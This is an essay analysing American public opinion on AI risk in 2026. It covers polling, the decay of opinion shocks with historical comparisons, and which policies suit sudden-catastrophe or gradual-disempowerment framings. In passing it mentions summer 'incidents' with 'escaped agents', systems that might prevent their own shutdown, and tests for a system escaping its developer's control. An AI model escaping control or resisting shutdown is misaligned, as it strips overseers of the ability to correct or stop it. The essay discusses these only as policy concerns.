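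Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but in Politico's poll only 26% thought those leaders were warning of existential risk as a marketing stunt. These findings are compatible, because someone who thinks a company is reckless has good reason to believe its own staff when they call its product dangerous.

Election campaigning is harder to rule out. Data centres featured in campaigns, and between Annenberg's two surveys opposition to them grew from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. Local campaigns may have caused this, or politicians may have taken up the issue after voters had already moved. Neither party seems to have won people over on AI policy as a whole. In July, 51% of adults told the Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on it, and in the Associated Press poll few people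 thought either party had an advantage.

Partisanship may still affect how people respond to warnings of catastrophe. In YouGov's figures, concern about the end of humanity rose only among liberals. It should have risen among conservatives too if the incidents had simply alarmed everyone who heard about them. In a September poll, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). One possible reason is that a Republican president was arguing against a slowdown. On the pace of development, the gap between Democrats and Republicans was nine points in YouGov's May poll and roughly 25 in the Associated Press poll. This is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because different pollsters ran the two polls. It would be worth checking, since laws are less likely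 to last if only one party takes the danger seriously.

Surveys from other countries could help separate the effect of the incidents from that of the midterms, because news of the incidents reached other countries but American campaign advertising mostly did not. If fear of losing control of AI had risen as much in Britain as in the United States, the midterms would be an unlikely cause. The available surveys don't allow that comparison. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the share of people worldwide who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, and that anxiety also rose. Those figures end before the incidents.

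In interviews YouGov published in May 2026, 32% of British participants brought up misuse and online harms, such as fraud and deepfakes. Their answers resemble those of the Americans who told Quinnipiac in September that they feared people using AI more than AI acting alone. The British participants were interviewed before the summer's incidents, so the fear of misuse, at least, did not depend on them. To measure what the incidents added, a pollster would need to have asked people in both countries, in the spring and again in the autumn, about losing control of AI.

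## How long support lasts after a shock and under slow harm

The polls of autumn 2026 recorded what Americans thought within weeks of the incidents and warnings. But Congress can spend years on a bill, and a regulator needs political backing for as long as the risk exists. Opinion can change much faster. In Battiston and colleagues' study, for example, a pessimistic politician increased demand for intervention, but the increase was gone about two months later.

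Public attention to an issue can fall while opinion stays steady, as mostly happened with climate change during the pandemic. A law can also stay in force long after both attention and opinion have changed.

### Why attention rises and falls

The economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that American attention to most domestic problems follows an "issue-attention cycle". At first, only experts are alarmed, although conditions are often at their worst. Then a dramatic series of events alarms the public, which is confident that the government can solve the problem quickly. People gradually learn how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. Interest declines as some people get discouraged, others avoid the subject because it feels threatening, and others get bored. By then a newer issue is usually attracting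 attention. Interest in the old one settles at a lower level, though typically a higher one than before the cycle began.

Downs added that the agencies and programmes set up while interest is high "almost always persist". He based the cycle on his own observation. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested it on 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal body. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade of activity, which came during or just after the peak in public concern. Where the periods before and after the peak decade could be compared, activity was on average 66% higher afterwards.

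The results vary widely around that average. By their counts, changes to welfare bodies were about twice as frequent per year after the 1960s peak as before it, while changes to transport bodies became slightly less frequent. Reorganising an agency also doesn't necessarily make it more effective. Still, the data support Downs's view that a surge of interest can have lasting effects.

Such a surge often starts with what political scientists call a focusing event. Birkland, in *After Disaster*, defines these as sudden calamities that make citizens and policymakers pay more attention to a problem and often press for solutions. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that they led to different kinds of politics. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 caused very visible damage and ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. The accident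 at Three Mile Island had less concrete political results, which Birkland attributes to its intangible effects and to a debate that was already highly polarised. The years of work on legislation before the oil spill were also an advantage, so an AI incident might achieve more if a bill already exists.

### Why demand falls when the government acts

Support for more regulation can also fall because people have got what they wanted. *The Public as Thermostat* (Wlezien, 1995) expresses this as R = P* − P, where P* is the amount of policy the public wants, P is the amount it has, and R is its demand for more. Suppose people want AI rules with a strength of 7 on some scale and the current rules are at 3, so R is 4. A law that raises the strength to 6 reduces R to 1, even though nobody has changed their mind about how strict the rules should be.

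Wlezien tested the idea on American surveys and budgets from 1977 to 1991. He measured demand as the share of people who thought the government spent too little on something minus the share who thought it spent too much. Each 1% increase in the defence budget, after inflation, lowered demand for more defence spending by 2.7 points, once he allowed for changes in how much Americans disliked the Soviet Union. The defence analysis has only 15 yearly observations, but the result was similar when he left out the two years with the largest increases.

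The public responded much less to social spending. A 1% increase in the total budget for five social programmes lowered demand by 0.18 points, and people mostly did not respond to the budgets of individual programmes. Wlezien suggests that they hear less about individual budgets. In a later Niskanen Center interview, *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), he and Stuart Soroka report that television and newspaper coverage gives people a good signal of which way policy is heading. A technical rule on AI testing that gets no coverage may therefore leave demand unchanged.

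An announcement that changes little could still reduce public demand for policy. In Wlezien's data, people reacted to budget decisions but showed no separate reaction to the money the government later spent. If people respond to AI policy the same way, a well-publicised voluntary agreement might satisfy them about as much as a binding law would.

Poll questions about whether AI companies have done enough, or whether AI is developing too fast, measure something close to R. If the figures fell after Congress passed a safety law, people might be satisfied with the law, but an opponent could say they had lost interest in safety. Pollsters could tell which was true by asking whether to keep, strengthen or repeal the law.

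*The Dynamics of Public Opinion* (Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues) applies the thermostat model to partisan issues and finds that opinion on issues of cultural change follows long-term trends instead. Nobody yet knows which type of issue AI will be. The parties have no settled positions on it, though the gap between their voters may be widening.

### How quickly a message wears off

Suppose a message raises support for an AI law by six points and the effect halves every two weeks. The effect would be 3 points after two weeks, 1.5 after four and about 0.4 after eight. If a campaign ran the message once in September, almost none of the effect would remain by a vote in late November.

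Real effects do not necessarily fade at a constant rate. In *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, Coppock (2017) ran 18 survey experiments on topics from gun control to free trade and questioned the same people again about ten days later. On average, 44% of the original effect remained. In one experiment, where people read newspaper opinion pieces, he also measured opinion after 30 days. The effect was 52% of its original size on day 10 and 50% on day 30. The table applies both patterns to a six-point effect.

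| Days after reading | Effect halves every two weeks | Pattern in the opinion-piece experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 points | 6.0 points |
| 10 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| 30 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| 56 | 0.4 | Not measured |

The second pattern is much better for campaigners. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) describes the initial effects as equivalent to 10 to 20 percentage points, which is also unusually large. The op-eds argued at length for particular policies, such as a flat tax, whereas many framing experiments change only a sentence or two.

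Coppock expected a message's effect to last longer if it gave people new information than if it made them put more weight on something they already knew, and he sorted the experiments accordingly. After ten days, 58% of the effect remained where he had predicted strong persistence, 34% where he had predicted moderate persistence and 18% where he had predicted weak persistence. Larger initial effects did not last longer than smaller ones. Coppock used judgement to sort the experiments and admits that, having seen the results, he would now classify some of them differently.

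Two of his experiments are especially relevant to warnings about AI. Only 15% of the effect of learning what most economists thought of a policy remained after ten days, compared with 93% of the effect of seeing research findings on whether the death penalty deters crime. A statement that leading scientists fear extinction might therefore lose most of its effect quickly, while an explanation of how developers could lose control of a system might have a more lasting effect. No one has tested this for AI, which is a very different subject from economic policy or the death penalty.

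Opposing messages add to the decay. Chong and Druckman found in 2010 that people who read competing messages some time apart tended to give more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who thought carefully about the first message and formed a firm opinion were more likely to keep that opinion. But for most of the public, the side that speaks last before a vote has an advantage, and on AI that may be the side with the larger advertising budget.

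*Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage* (2022), by Brendan Nyhan, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood, describes a four-wave survey experiment that randomly varied what Americans read about climate change. The last wave had 2,898 participants. Science articles made people's beliefs more accurate, but Porter calls the gains "fleeting" in GW Today's *Study*. Articles casting doubt on the science almost eliminated the gains.

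The effects of messages don't always fade so fast. *How long do news framing effects last?* (2016), a review of experiments that measured opinion more than once, concludes that most found effects lasting beyond the first exposure, but that how long they last depends heavily on whether people also see competing frames. The longest-lasting results come from social media advertisements. *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions* reports effects on climate opinion in two of three sets of tests, with measurements up to 229 days after the advertisements began. These were quasi-experiments, which lack full random assignment, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the result.

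### What happened after sudden shocks

The Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011 had very different effects in different countries. In the United States, Gallup found 57% in favour of nuclear power just before the accident and 57% again a year later. Support then fell to 44% by 2016, without another accident, and later recovered to around 60%. Comparing only 2011 with 2016 could make Fukushima seem responsible for a fall that came years afterwards.

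In 2010, Angela Merkel's government extended the working lives of Germany's nuclear reactors. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the government shut the oldest ones immediately, and in June parliament voted to close the rest by the end of 2022. Most Germans supported this at the time. When the last three reactors closed in April 2023, after a short extension during the energy crisis, a poll for the broadcaster ARD found that 59% thought the exit was wrong and 34% thought it was right.

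Germany's nuclear phase-out outlasted the public opinion that produced it. The country had an anti-nuclear movement dating from the 1970s, a Green party in parliament and an earlier phase-out law to return to, so the Fukushima accident gave organised opponents of nuclear power their opportunity. The United States had no comparable law. After the decision, German reactor operators planned for closure, which made the phase-out harder to reverse every year.

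Polling on gun control provides a better record of how opinion changes, because American mass shootings recur and Gallup has asked the same question for decades. The table shows the share of Americans who wanted stricter laws on the sale of firearms.

| Shooting | Before | Soon after | Later the same year or the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandy Hook, December 2012 | 43% (October 2011) | 58% (December 2012) | 49% (October 2013) |
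| Parkland, February 2018 | 60% (October 2017) | 67% (March 2018) | 61% (October 2018) |
| Uvalde, May 2022 | 52% (October 2021) | 66% (June 2022) | 57% (October 2022) |

After both Sandy Hook and Uvalde, support for gun control rose by about 15 points and then fell by nine within ten months, so part of the gain remained. The increase after Parkland looks smaller partly because the earlier poll was taken only a few days after the Las Vegas massacre.

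Congress passed a modest gun law a month after Uvalde, so the fall in support that year could be thermostatic, meaning that people want less new policy once government has acted. But support fell by nine points after Sandy Hook even though Congress passed nothing, so time alone seems to have been enough to lower it. The 2022 law survived the decline partly because Congress acted within weeks. In 2013 the Senate did not vote on a bill to extend background checks until four months after the shooting, and the bill won 54 votes when it needed 60. The two bills also differed in content and in how many Republicans were willing to support them.

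*The Day After*, the film about nuclear war that Trippenbach and colleagues credit with mobilising the public, is a weaker example than its reputation suggests. About 100 million Americans watched it on 20 November 1983, but surveys before and after found little change in opinion on arms policy. Most Americans already supported a freeze on nuclear weapons, and a huge crowd had marched for one in New York in June 1982. A year after the broadcast, Ronald Reagan, who opposed a freeze, won re-election with 49 states.

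The film did affect Reagan, who wrote in his diary after an early viewing that it had left him "greatly depressed". In 1987 he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a class of missiles and lasted until 2019. Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power explains the treaty much better than the film does. If the film contributed, it was more likely through its effect on Reagan than through a lasting change in public opinion.

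### What happened with slow harms

Tobacco is the most encouraging case of slow harm. Smoking kills people one at a time, decades after they start. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who believed it caused lung cancer rose from 44% in 1958 to 78% in 1968, four years after the Surgeon General's report. Support for restrictions took much longer to grow. In 2003, 31% wanted to ban smoking in all public places, and by 2011, 59% did. The share of adults who smoke fell from about 42% in 1965 to less than 12% in 2022.

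Policies accumulated too, from warning labels in the 1960s to a ban on broadcast advertising in 1971 and federal regulation of cigarettes in 2009. Public support kept rising as the rules became stricter, which is the opposite of what the thermostatic model predicts and closer to what Atkinson and colleagues call cultural change. *A linear approach to issue attention* (2013) summarises an argument by the political scientists Rogan Kersh and James Morone that attention to some health problems builds towards extensive government action instead of fading. The triggers they identify include social disapproval, medical evidence, pressure groups and efforts to demonise an industry. Early restrictions may also have created support for later ones, because people who get used to smoke-free offices soon notice the smoke in restaurants.

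Lead in petrol harmed children's brains gradually, and no single child's exposure was newsworthy. Pollsters recorded little of what the public thought about it. Even so, the policy of removing it was one of the most durable in American environmental history. The government began to phase lead out in the 1970s, cut the permitted amount by about 90% in the mid-1980s and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996. The typical level of lead in young children's blood fell from about 15 micrograms per decilitre in the late 1970s to less than 1.

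Technology helped to make the policy permanent. From 1975, most new American cars had catalytic converters, which reduce other pollutants but are destroyed by lead. Each year more drivers owned a car that needed unleaded petrol, and more refineries and filling stations had invested in supplying it. Some drivers used the cheaper leaded fuel anyway, so the government still had to enforce the rules, but it did not need the public to be very worried about lead.

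Climate change has worried far more people but led to much less durable policy. In Gallup polls, 41% of Americans said they worried "a great deal" about global warming in 2007, 25% in 2011 and 45% in 2017. Even 25% is a large share by the standards of most issues. Yet the United States has never had a national carbon price. A bill to limit emissions passed the House of Representatives in 2009 but never reached a vote in the Senate.

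Any serious climate law raises costs for people who burn fuel, which is nearly everyone, and threatens industries that employ many voters. Replacing lead in petrol was cheap by comparison. The parties also divided over climate change, so a new government could undo what the previous one had done.

### What keeps a reform alive

Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) offers the best general explanation of these differences. He argues that after a reform passes, the groups that lost can try to reverse it once the public has stopped watching. A reform survives if it weakens the institutions that served the old policy and gives new groups a reason to defend the new one. Companies that invest expecting the rules to stay, and people who organise their work around them, have such a reason.

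His cases include two American reforms that economists admired. In 1978, Congress deregulated airlines and arranged to abolish the board that had set fares and routes. New airlines entered the market and old ones rebuilt their networks, so within a few years hardly anyone could have gone back to the old system. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many special tax breaks in return for lower rates. Its benefits were spread thinly over millions of taxpayers, so none of them had much reason to defend it. The committees that could grant new tax breaks kept their power, and Congress gradually restored many of the breaks it had removed.

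Peters and Hogwood describe a similar process inside government. Once an agency exists, it has staff whose jobs depend on it and clients who may have a legal right to be consulted. Later arguments are about how to change a programme rather than whether the problem is the government's business. These staff and clients may also resist improvements, so an agency can survive while doing its job badly.

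American environmental policy around 1970 fits this account well. Congress passed the Clean Air Act and President Nixon created the Environmental Protection Agency that year, near the peak of the public interest Downs described. Resources for the Future's *environment an enduring concern* reviewed a decade of polls and found that people had largely stopped naming pollution among the "biggest" problems, but that support for environmental protection had lasted. A later article, Resources for the Future's *public opinion on the environment*, reports that all social groups shared this concern, though most people had no idea of the pros and cons of the toxic waste bill then under consideration. After the brief peak of attention, the law and the agency remained, along with a broad majority who supported environmental protection but paid little attention to it. Decades of fairly steady concern about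 climate change have not led to a comparable national law.

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 is a hard test for Patashnik's argument. It subsidised clean energy instead of taxing fossil fuels, and much of the new investment went to districts that Republicans represented. Some of those Republicans asked their leaders to keep the tax credits. But in July 2025, Congress ended or shortened many of them, including those for wind, solar and electric cars. Patashnik's defenders could answer that three years was too short for the companies building new factories to gain political power, and that some credits backed by established industries survived. That is plausible, but it also means that creating beneficiaries does not guarantee a policy will last if a determined government takes office before they have organised.

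### Where AI may not fit the pattern

Downs thought the cycle applied mainly to problems that harm a minority, usually less than 15% of the population, while a majority or a powerful minority benefits from the arrangements that cause them. These problems also lack drama, or lose it once the television pictures stop. AI fits this description fairly well at present, since far more people use it than have lost a job to it. If AI replaced most office workers, the people harmed would no longer be a small minority, and they would be unlikely to lose interest out of boredom.

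AI incidents also recur, as mass shootings do, and each one can renew attention before the effect of the last has worn off. Research on misinformation gives some reason to think reminders help. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* tested whether repeating a message after ten days would keep its effect stronger at 30 days. An incident is a less reliable reminder than a message researchers send on schedule. People may also come to regard escaped agents as normal, much as Twitter users stopped remarking on unusual weather. The gun polls suggest that each shock leaves some extra support, but much less than the first surveys indicate.

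Rapid technical change makes it harder to write a law that lasts. Lead did not change between 1973 and 1996, so a limit on grams of lead per gallon of gasoline still meant what Congress and the regulators had intended. If developers learned to get the same abilities from smaller AI models, a rule that applies to models above a certain size could remain law for decades but cover none of the dangerous ones after two years. Letting an agency update the definition would help, but a government that wanted weaker rules could use the same power.

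It is also unclear who would defend an AI safety law once the public had lost interest. Firms that test models would gain from compulsory testing, and insurers might want it too. Unions and parents' groups could defend rules that protect their members. Some of the richest companies in the world would oppose the law, although a company that had already paid to comply might want to keep it so that its competitors had to comply too.

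Gradual disempowerment would weaken this defence in a way not seen in any of the historical cases. The reforms Patashnik studied lasted because airlines, employees and officials had the power to protect what they had gained. If AI systems take over the inspectors' work and the unions' members lose their jobs, the law may still have supporters, but they will have fewer ways to influence the government.

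## Which policies each framing supports

How a danger is described affects which policies people think would help. Someone who has just heard that an AI system might seize power will think job retraining is irrelevant, and an accounts clerk who expects software to replace her won't see how a treaty on superintelligence would help. The framing campaigners choose therefore partly determines which laws they can plausibly ask for.

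### Matching the remedy to the harm

Sudden-catastrophe framing suits measures that stop a dangerous system before it does something irreversible. A pause would keep companies from building more capable systems until someone knows how to control them, and a ban on superintelligence would permanently rule out the most dangerous kind. A shutdown power, or "kill switch", is a last resort that works only if people notice the problem in time and the system can't prevent the shutdown. Treaties address the fear that a country will fall behind if it holds back alone.

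Policies that fit slow erosion include retraining and other protection for workers, redistribution of income, competition law to limit the power of the largest companies, and limits on what software can decide without a person. A kill switch is little use against this kind of harm. For example, if a welfare office can no longer decide claims without its software, switching the software off stops the payments.

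Kulveit and colleagues want to protect people's influence as well as their incomes. They propose measuring how much of the economy, culture and government AI runs, for example by tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. They would require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI systems' ownership of assets, and tax AI-generated revenue to support people and subsidise human participation in key sectors. They also suggest faster and more representative democratic processes, AI output that people can understand, and AI delegates that argue for people's interests.

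They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps. The more value a limit gives up, the more a company gains by evading it, and a country that adopts one alone may lose ground to others. So they also call for research into how to keep whole societies, and not just individual AI systems, serving human interests.

Independent testing, incident reporting and liability fit both framings, but the details would differ. Testers would check whether a system can escape its developer's control to prevent a catastrophe, and whether an office could still do its work without the system to prevent slow erosion. Liability, which makes companies pay for harm their products cause, works best when a victim can take the company responsible to court. It could deter a company from selling a chatbot that endangers teenagers. But nobody could sue after human extinction, and no single company would be to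 blame for a gradual loss of political influence.

### Stopping, slowing or setting standards

The measure with the most support in the polls of late 2026 fits both framings. In the Quinnipiac University Poll of 30 September, 86% of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it.

Support for stopping AI depends on what else people can choose. Quinnipiac also offered people four options for the pace of development, and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47% chose slowing down. A CBS News poll that month also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

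A pause gets much more support when people don't have to choose between it and a slowdown. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that has campaigned for a pause, found that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove their systems safe. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. These figures total well over 100%, so many people must have supported both. Some of them would presumably choose slower development if they had to pick one.

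Polls on superintelligence show majorities against building it. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a late September survey of 1,000 registered voters by the communications firm Bryson Gillette. In the survey, 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, and 61% thought people would keep little or no control over it. The survey defined superintelligent AI as AI that outperforms people at almost any task, from doing science to planning and persuading.

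On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban it. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the proposal, and more than two-thirds agreed with it. The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause on advanced AI until a new regulator has set rules, so this figure doesn't measure support for the ban alone.

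The bill also covers more than the kind of AI Bryson Gillette asked about. According to Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would apply to any system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A system could meet that definition without being smarter than people at nearly everything. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. Opponents could therefore argue that the bill would ban products people already use, and that argument might reduce support for it.

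The clearest evidence on how voters choose between policies comes from a June poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, reported in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to an outright ban by 66% to 21%. They also preferred a required review to a voluntary one by 65% to 22%. The group has an interest in the first and third results, but the second is less helpful to advocates of a ban.

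### Data centres as a substitute for AI policy

Limiting data centres is one of the few ways local voters can slow AI directly. The idea has become popular, though support varies with the question asked. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 61% opposed a data centre in their area by early summer. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) puts opposition at 67%, with 32% in favour. According to VanderHart's *Oregonians are extremely skeptical of data centers, new polling suggests* (2026), two-thirds of Oregon voters supported a temporary block on new AI data centres and nearly 75% opposed tax breaks for them.

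Opposition was lower in a poll by Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises leading AI labs, than in the Fox News poll. Axios (2026) reported that 34% of Milltown's respondents would oppose a data centre near their home and 38% would support one. The other 28% took neither side, compared with about 1% in the Fox News poll. People without a firm view may have opposed data centres when Fox News gave them little room to stay neutral. Nearly half of Milltown's respondents supported a temporary construction ban, and only 16% opposed one.

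The AI Policy Institute's poll shows how much these answers depend on the alternative offered. When the alternative to a ban was a local data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban. When the data centre came with mandatory safeguards, such as safety, transparency and worker protections, support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% preferred the data centre. The AI Policy Institute calls this "the same ban, two framings", but the data centre in the second question was better as well as differently described.

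People also oppose data centres for reasons that have little to do with losing control of AI. In a Quinnipiac poll from March, 65% opposed one in their community, with 72% citing electricity costs and 64% water use (Texas Scorecard, 2026). Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, by contrast, presented their bill for a national moratorium as a way to ensure "the safety of humanity" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). The two groups can support the same moratorium for now. But if a company built its own power plant and recycled its water, many local opponents might be satisfied, even though the data centre would still train the same AI systems.

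### What people would give up

Most polls ask whether people want safety without mentioning what they might have to give up for it. *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025), from the advocacy group Demand Progress, reports a poll in which 79% of voters wanted companies to prove their systems safe before release, while 57% wanted more government oversight "even if it means slower AI progress". The questions were about different measures, so the mention of slower progress may explain only part of the 22-point gap.

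People who think AI is developing too fast might also see a delay as a benefit. But they made up only 64% of respondents in the Associated Press poll, well below Quinnipiac's 86%, which suggests that some people who are content with the pace would also accept a delay. Likewise, 77% of Americans in Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right, even if that delayed breakthroughs.

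Public support for caution appears weaker when it could mean falling behind China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters favoured a careful approach to manage risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. That question let people choose caution without accepting that China would take the lead. An undated Public First poll stated the tradeoff more directly, asking Americans to choose between staying at the technological frontier and developing AI responsibly even if another country, such as China, took the lead. In that poll, 43% chose staying at the frontier and 35% chose responsible development.

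This fits a June Pew Research Center survey in which 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, while 22% said it was not too important or not at all important. People who warn of a sudden catastrophe can answer the fear of China by pointing out that a lead is worth little if the winner loses control of the system. They can also offer a treaty as a remedy. Some conservative men in the Engagious focus groups worried that nothing would bind China if the United States regulated itself, and most of them supported a binding international agreement.

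None of these questions includes a drawback that people would notice in their own lives, such as higher taxes, a worse chatbot or a medicine delayed by two years, though opponents of a real bill would bring up all three.

### Jobs, incomes and automated decisions

In the Associated Press poll, protecting workers was about as popular a goal as keeping AI under human control, but people support goals more readily than specific measures. The Argument found that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, and in Public First's poll more people called a new tax on the use of AI models a bad idea than a good one.

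An older survey shows how widely support can vary between remedies for the same harm. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected county, town and city officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. More officials expected AI to reduce jobs in their community (48%) than to increase them (17%). Most thought the country would benefit from retraining (76%) and stronger competition law (58%). A universal basic income was the only policy that met strong opposition, with 24% for it and 58% against, including 45% who strongly disagreed.

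The officials answered when AI was much less capable, and they aren't a sample of the public. But their answers show that people can expect job losses and still reject the most direct way of replacing lost wages. Hatz and colleagues also found that Democrats and Republicans differed more over policies than over what AI would do. If that is still true, a more convincing account of job losses may not bring the parties closer on redistribution.

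Messages about jobs seem to affect support for some policies more than others. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, support for a robot tax was higher after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic one, while the optimistic and balanced statements raised support for innovation tax credits by 3.3 and 3.6 points. In these cases, people moved towards the policy that fitted what they had read. The result for redistribution is harder to use, because that category combined a universal income with minimum wages, lower taxes on labour and higher unemployment benefits.

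Battiston and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Anelli and colleagues (2025) showed workers videos of AI performing the main task of their occupation. The videos affected support for a tax on automation and for AI regulation, but not for traditional redistribution. People who see AI doing their job may want government restrictions on the technology more than government compensation.

There is much less evidence on measures against a gradual loss of influence. The closest figures also come from the local officials. Among them, 55% favoured stricter requirements for AI in judicial decisions and 52% favoured audits of hiring systems for bias. These measures would keep some decisions under human scrutiny, but they are very different from restricting AI systems' ownership of assets. Pollsters have rarely asked about such proposals, and many respondents would need an explanation to answer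 meaningfully.

### Measures people already favour

The six measures that participants in the Engagious groups supported, whether or not they feared a catastrophe, were:

- tests of AI systems for risks by the Department of Energy
- compulsory reporting of worrying incidents by AI labs
- a "kill switch" for use in a crisis
- stronger export controls on AI chips
- freedom for states to pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing
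- more say for citizens over data centres

The firm's script began with lost jobs and harm to children, but none of these measures would save jobs, and only some state laws might protect children. Trippenbach and colleagues hope for roughly this result, in which worry about everyday harms leads to laws that also guard against catastrophe. Such laws could disappoint supporters who later lose their jobs anyway.

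The finding also suggests that framing matters less for measures that are already popular, partly because an equally persuasive message adds fewer percentage points when support is already high. If a message multiplies the odds that someone supports a measure by 1.5, a measure with 50% support, or odds of one to one, would rise to 60%, while a measure with 86% support would rise only to about 90%. Johanna's experiment fits this pattern, because all three of her articles raised support for a regulatory agency by similar amounts, while support for a pause rose most after the frightening article.

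Other evidence suggests that worry still makes a difference. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) survey from February and March, 83% of those who expected AI to have a very negative impact on the country said the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 43% of those who expected a very positive impact. The second group had only 84 people, and pessimists may differ from optimists in other ways, such as how much they trust companies. Even so, the 40-point gap is too large to assume that everyone wants more regulation regardless of what they think of AI. But only 4% of the optimists thought the government had done too much, so a campaign for modest rules would meet little resistance from them.

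Public support may depend more on how a policy is described than on how the risk is framed. Conservatives in the Engagious groups accepted regulation "grudgingly" after hearing about present problems and future risks, and in both rounds they preferred specific measures to "more regulation". They distrusted bureaucracy, so a specific test with a clear purpose may have seemed safer to them than broader government power.

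A proper test would randomly assign people to read about a slow or a sudden harm, then ask everyone about the same list of measures. If the two framings build support for different measures, the slow text should raise support for retraining more than for a pause, and the sudden text should raise support for a pause more than for retraining. Neither should much affect support for independent testing.

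### Trust in government and companies

Support for regulation also varies with whom and what people trust. *Public Opinion and the Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 national survey of Americans. People who trusted the government more, or saw more risk in AI, were more likely to support slowing its development or banning advanced systems. People who trusted AI companies and the technology were less likely to support these measures. These are correlations, so they don't show that a change in trust would change support.

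Americans' distrust of companies should increase their support for AI rules, while their distrust of government should reduce it. In a Demand Progress poll reported by Common Dreams, 8% of Democrats, 9% of independents and 18% of Republicans trusted companies to "adequately prioritize safety". *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 39% said neither party could do a good job of handling AI. Some liberals in the Engagious groups wanted the six measures but expected companies to flout them or officials to enforce them badly, and one woman asked who was "regulating the regulators".

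Voters preferred government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24% in the AI Policy Institute's poll. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, people's top choices for who should decide on the development of advanced AI included international and independent scientific organisations as well as national regulators. The word "independent" may therefore partly explain Quinnipiac's 86%, because people can support an independent check on companies without having to trust politicians.

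A slow-erosion message about gradual disempowerment may lower trust in government, because it warns that governments could stop needing their citizens. In the experiment by Wuttke and colleagues, reading about the risks of AI in public services lowered that trust. If Bullock and colleagues' correlation is causal, such a message could weaken support for giving the government new powers over AI. However, most of Wuttke and colleagues' respondents wanted the state to use less AI, and supporting a law that limits the government's own use of it requires less trust in officials.

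### From support to law

By late October 2026, Congress had passed no general law on AI safety. It had, however, passed the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which Mousicos overlooks in writing that there were no federal AI laws. The act made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated fakes. It addressed a present harm with identifiable victims. Several large technology companies supported it, and the House passed it by 409 votes to 2.

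The two bills that match the catastrophe framing have done worse. When Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez released their data centre bill in March, Mollenkamp called it unlikely to advance in a Republican-controlled Congress (*Data center moratorium pitched as counter to AI impacts*). The superintelligence bill, which would also direct the government to seek international agreements (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*), has not become law either. These failures are weak evidence about the framing, because a strong bill on jobs from the same sponsors would probably have stalled too.

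Public opinion may be more effective at blocking unpopular proposals than at passing popular ones. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Overriding state laws had the least support of any proposal in the AI Policy Institute's poll. Senators had other reasons to reject the ban, including objections from state governments, and they could reject it without agreeing on a new rule.

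That vote left the states free to act. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It left out the liability and shutdown provisions of SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed a year earlier. Its passage supports the view of Soares's friend that a weaker bill might have passed, although the law does much less than Soares wanted.

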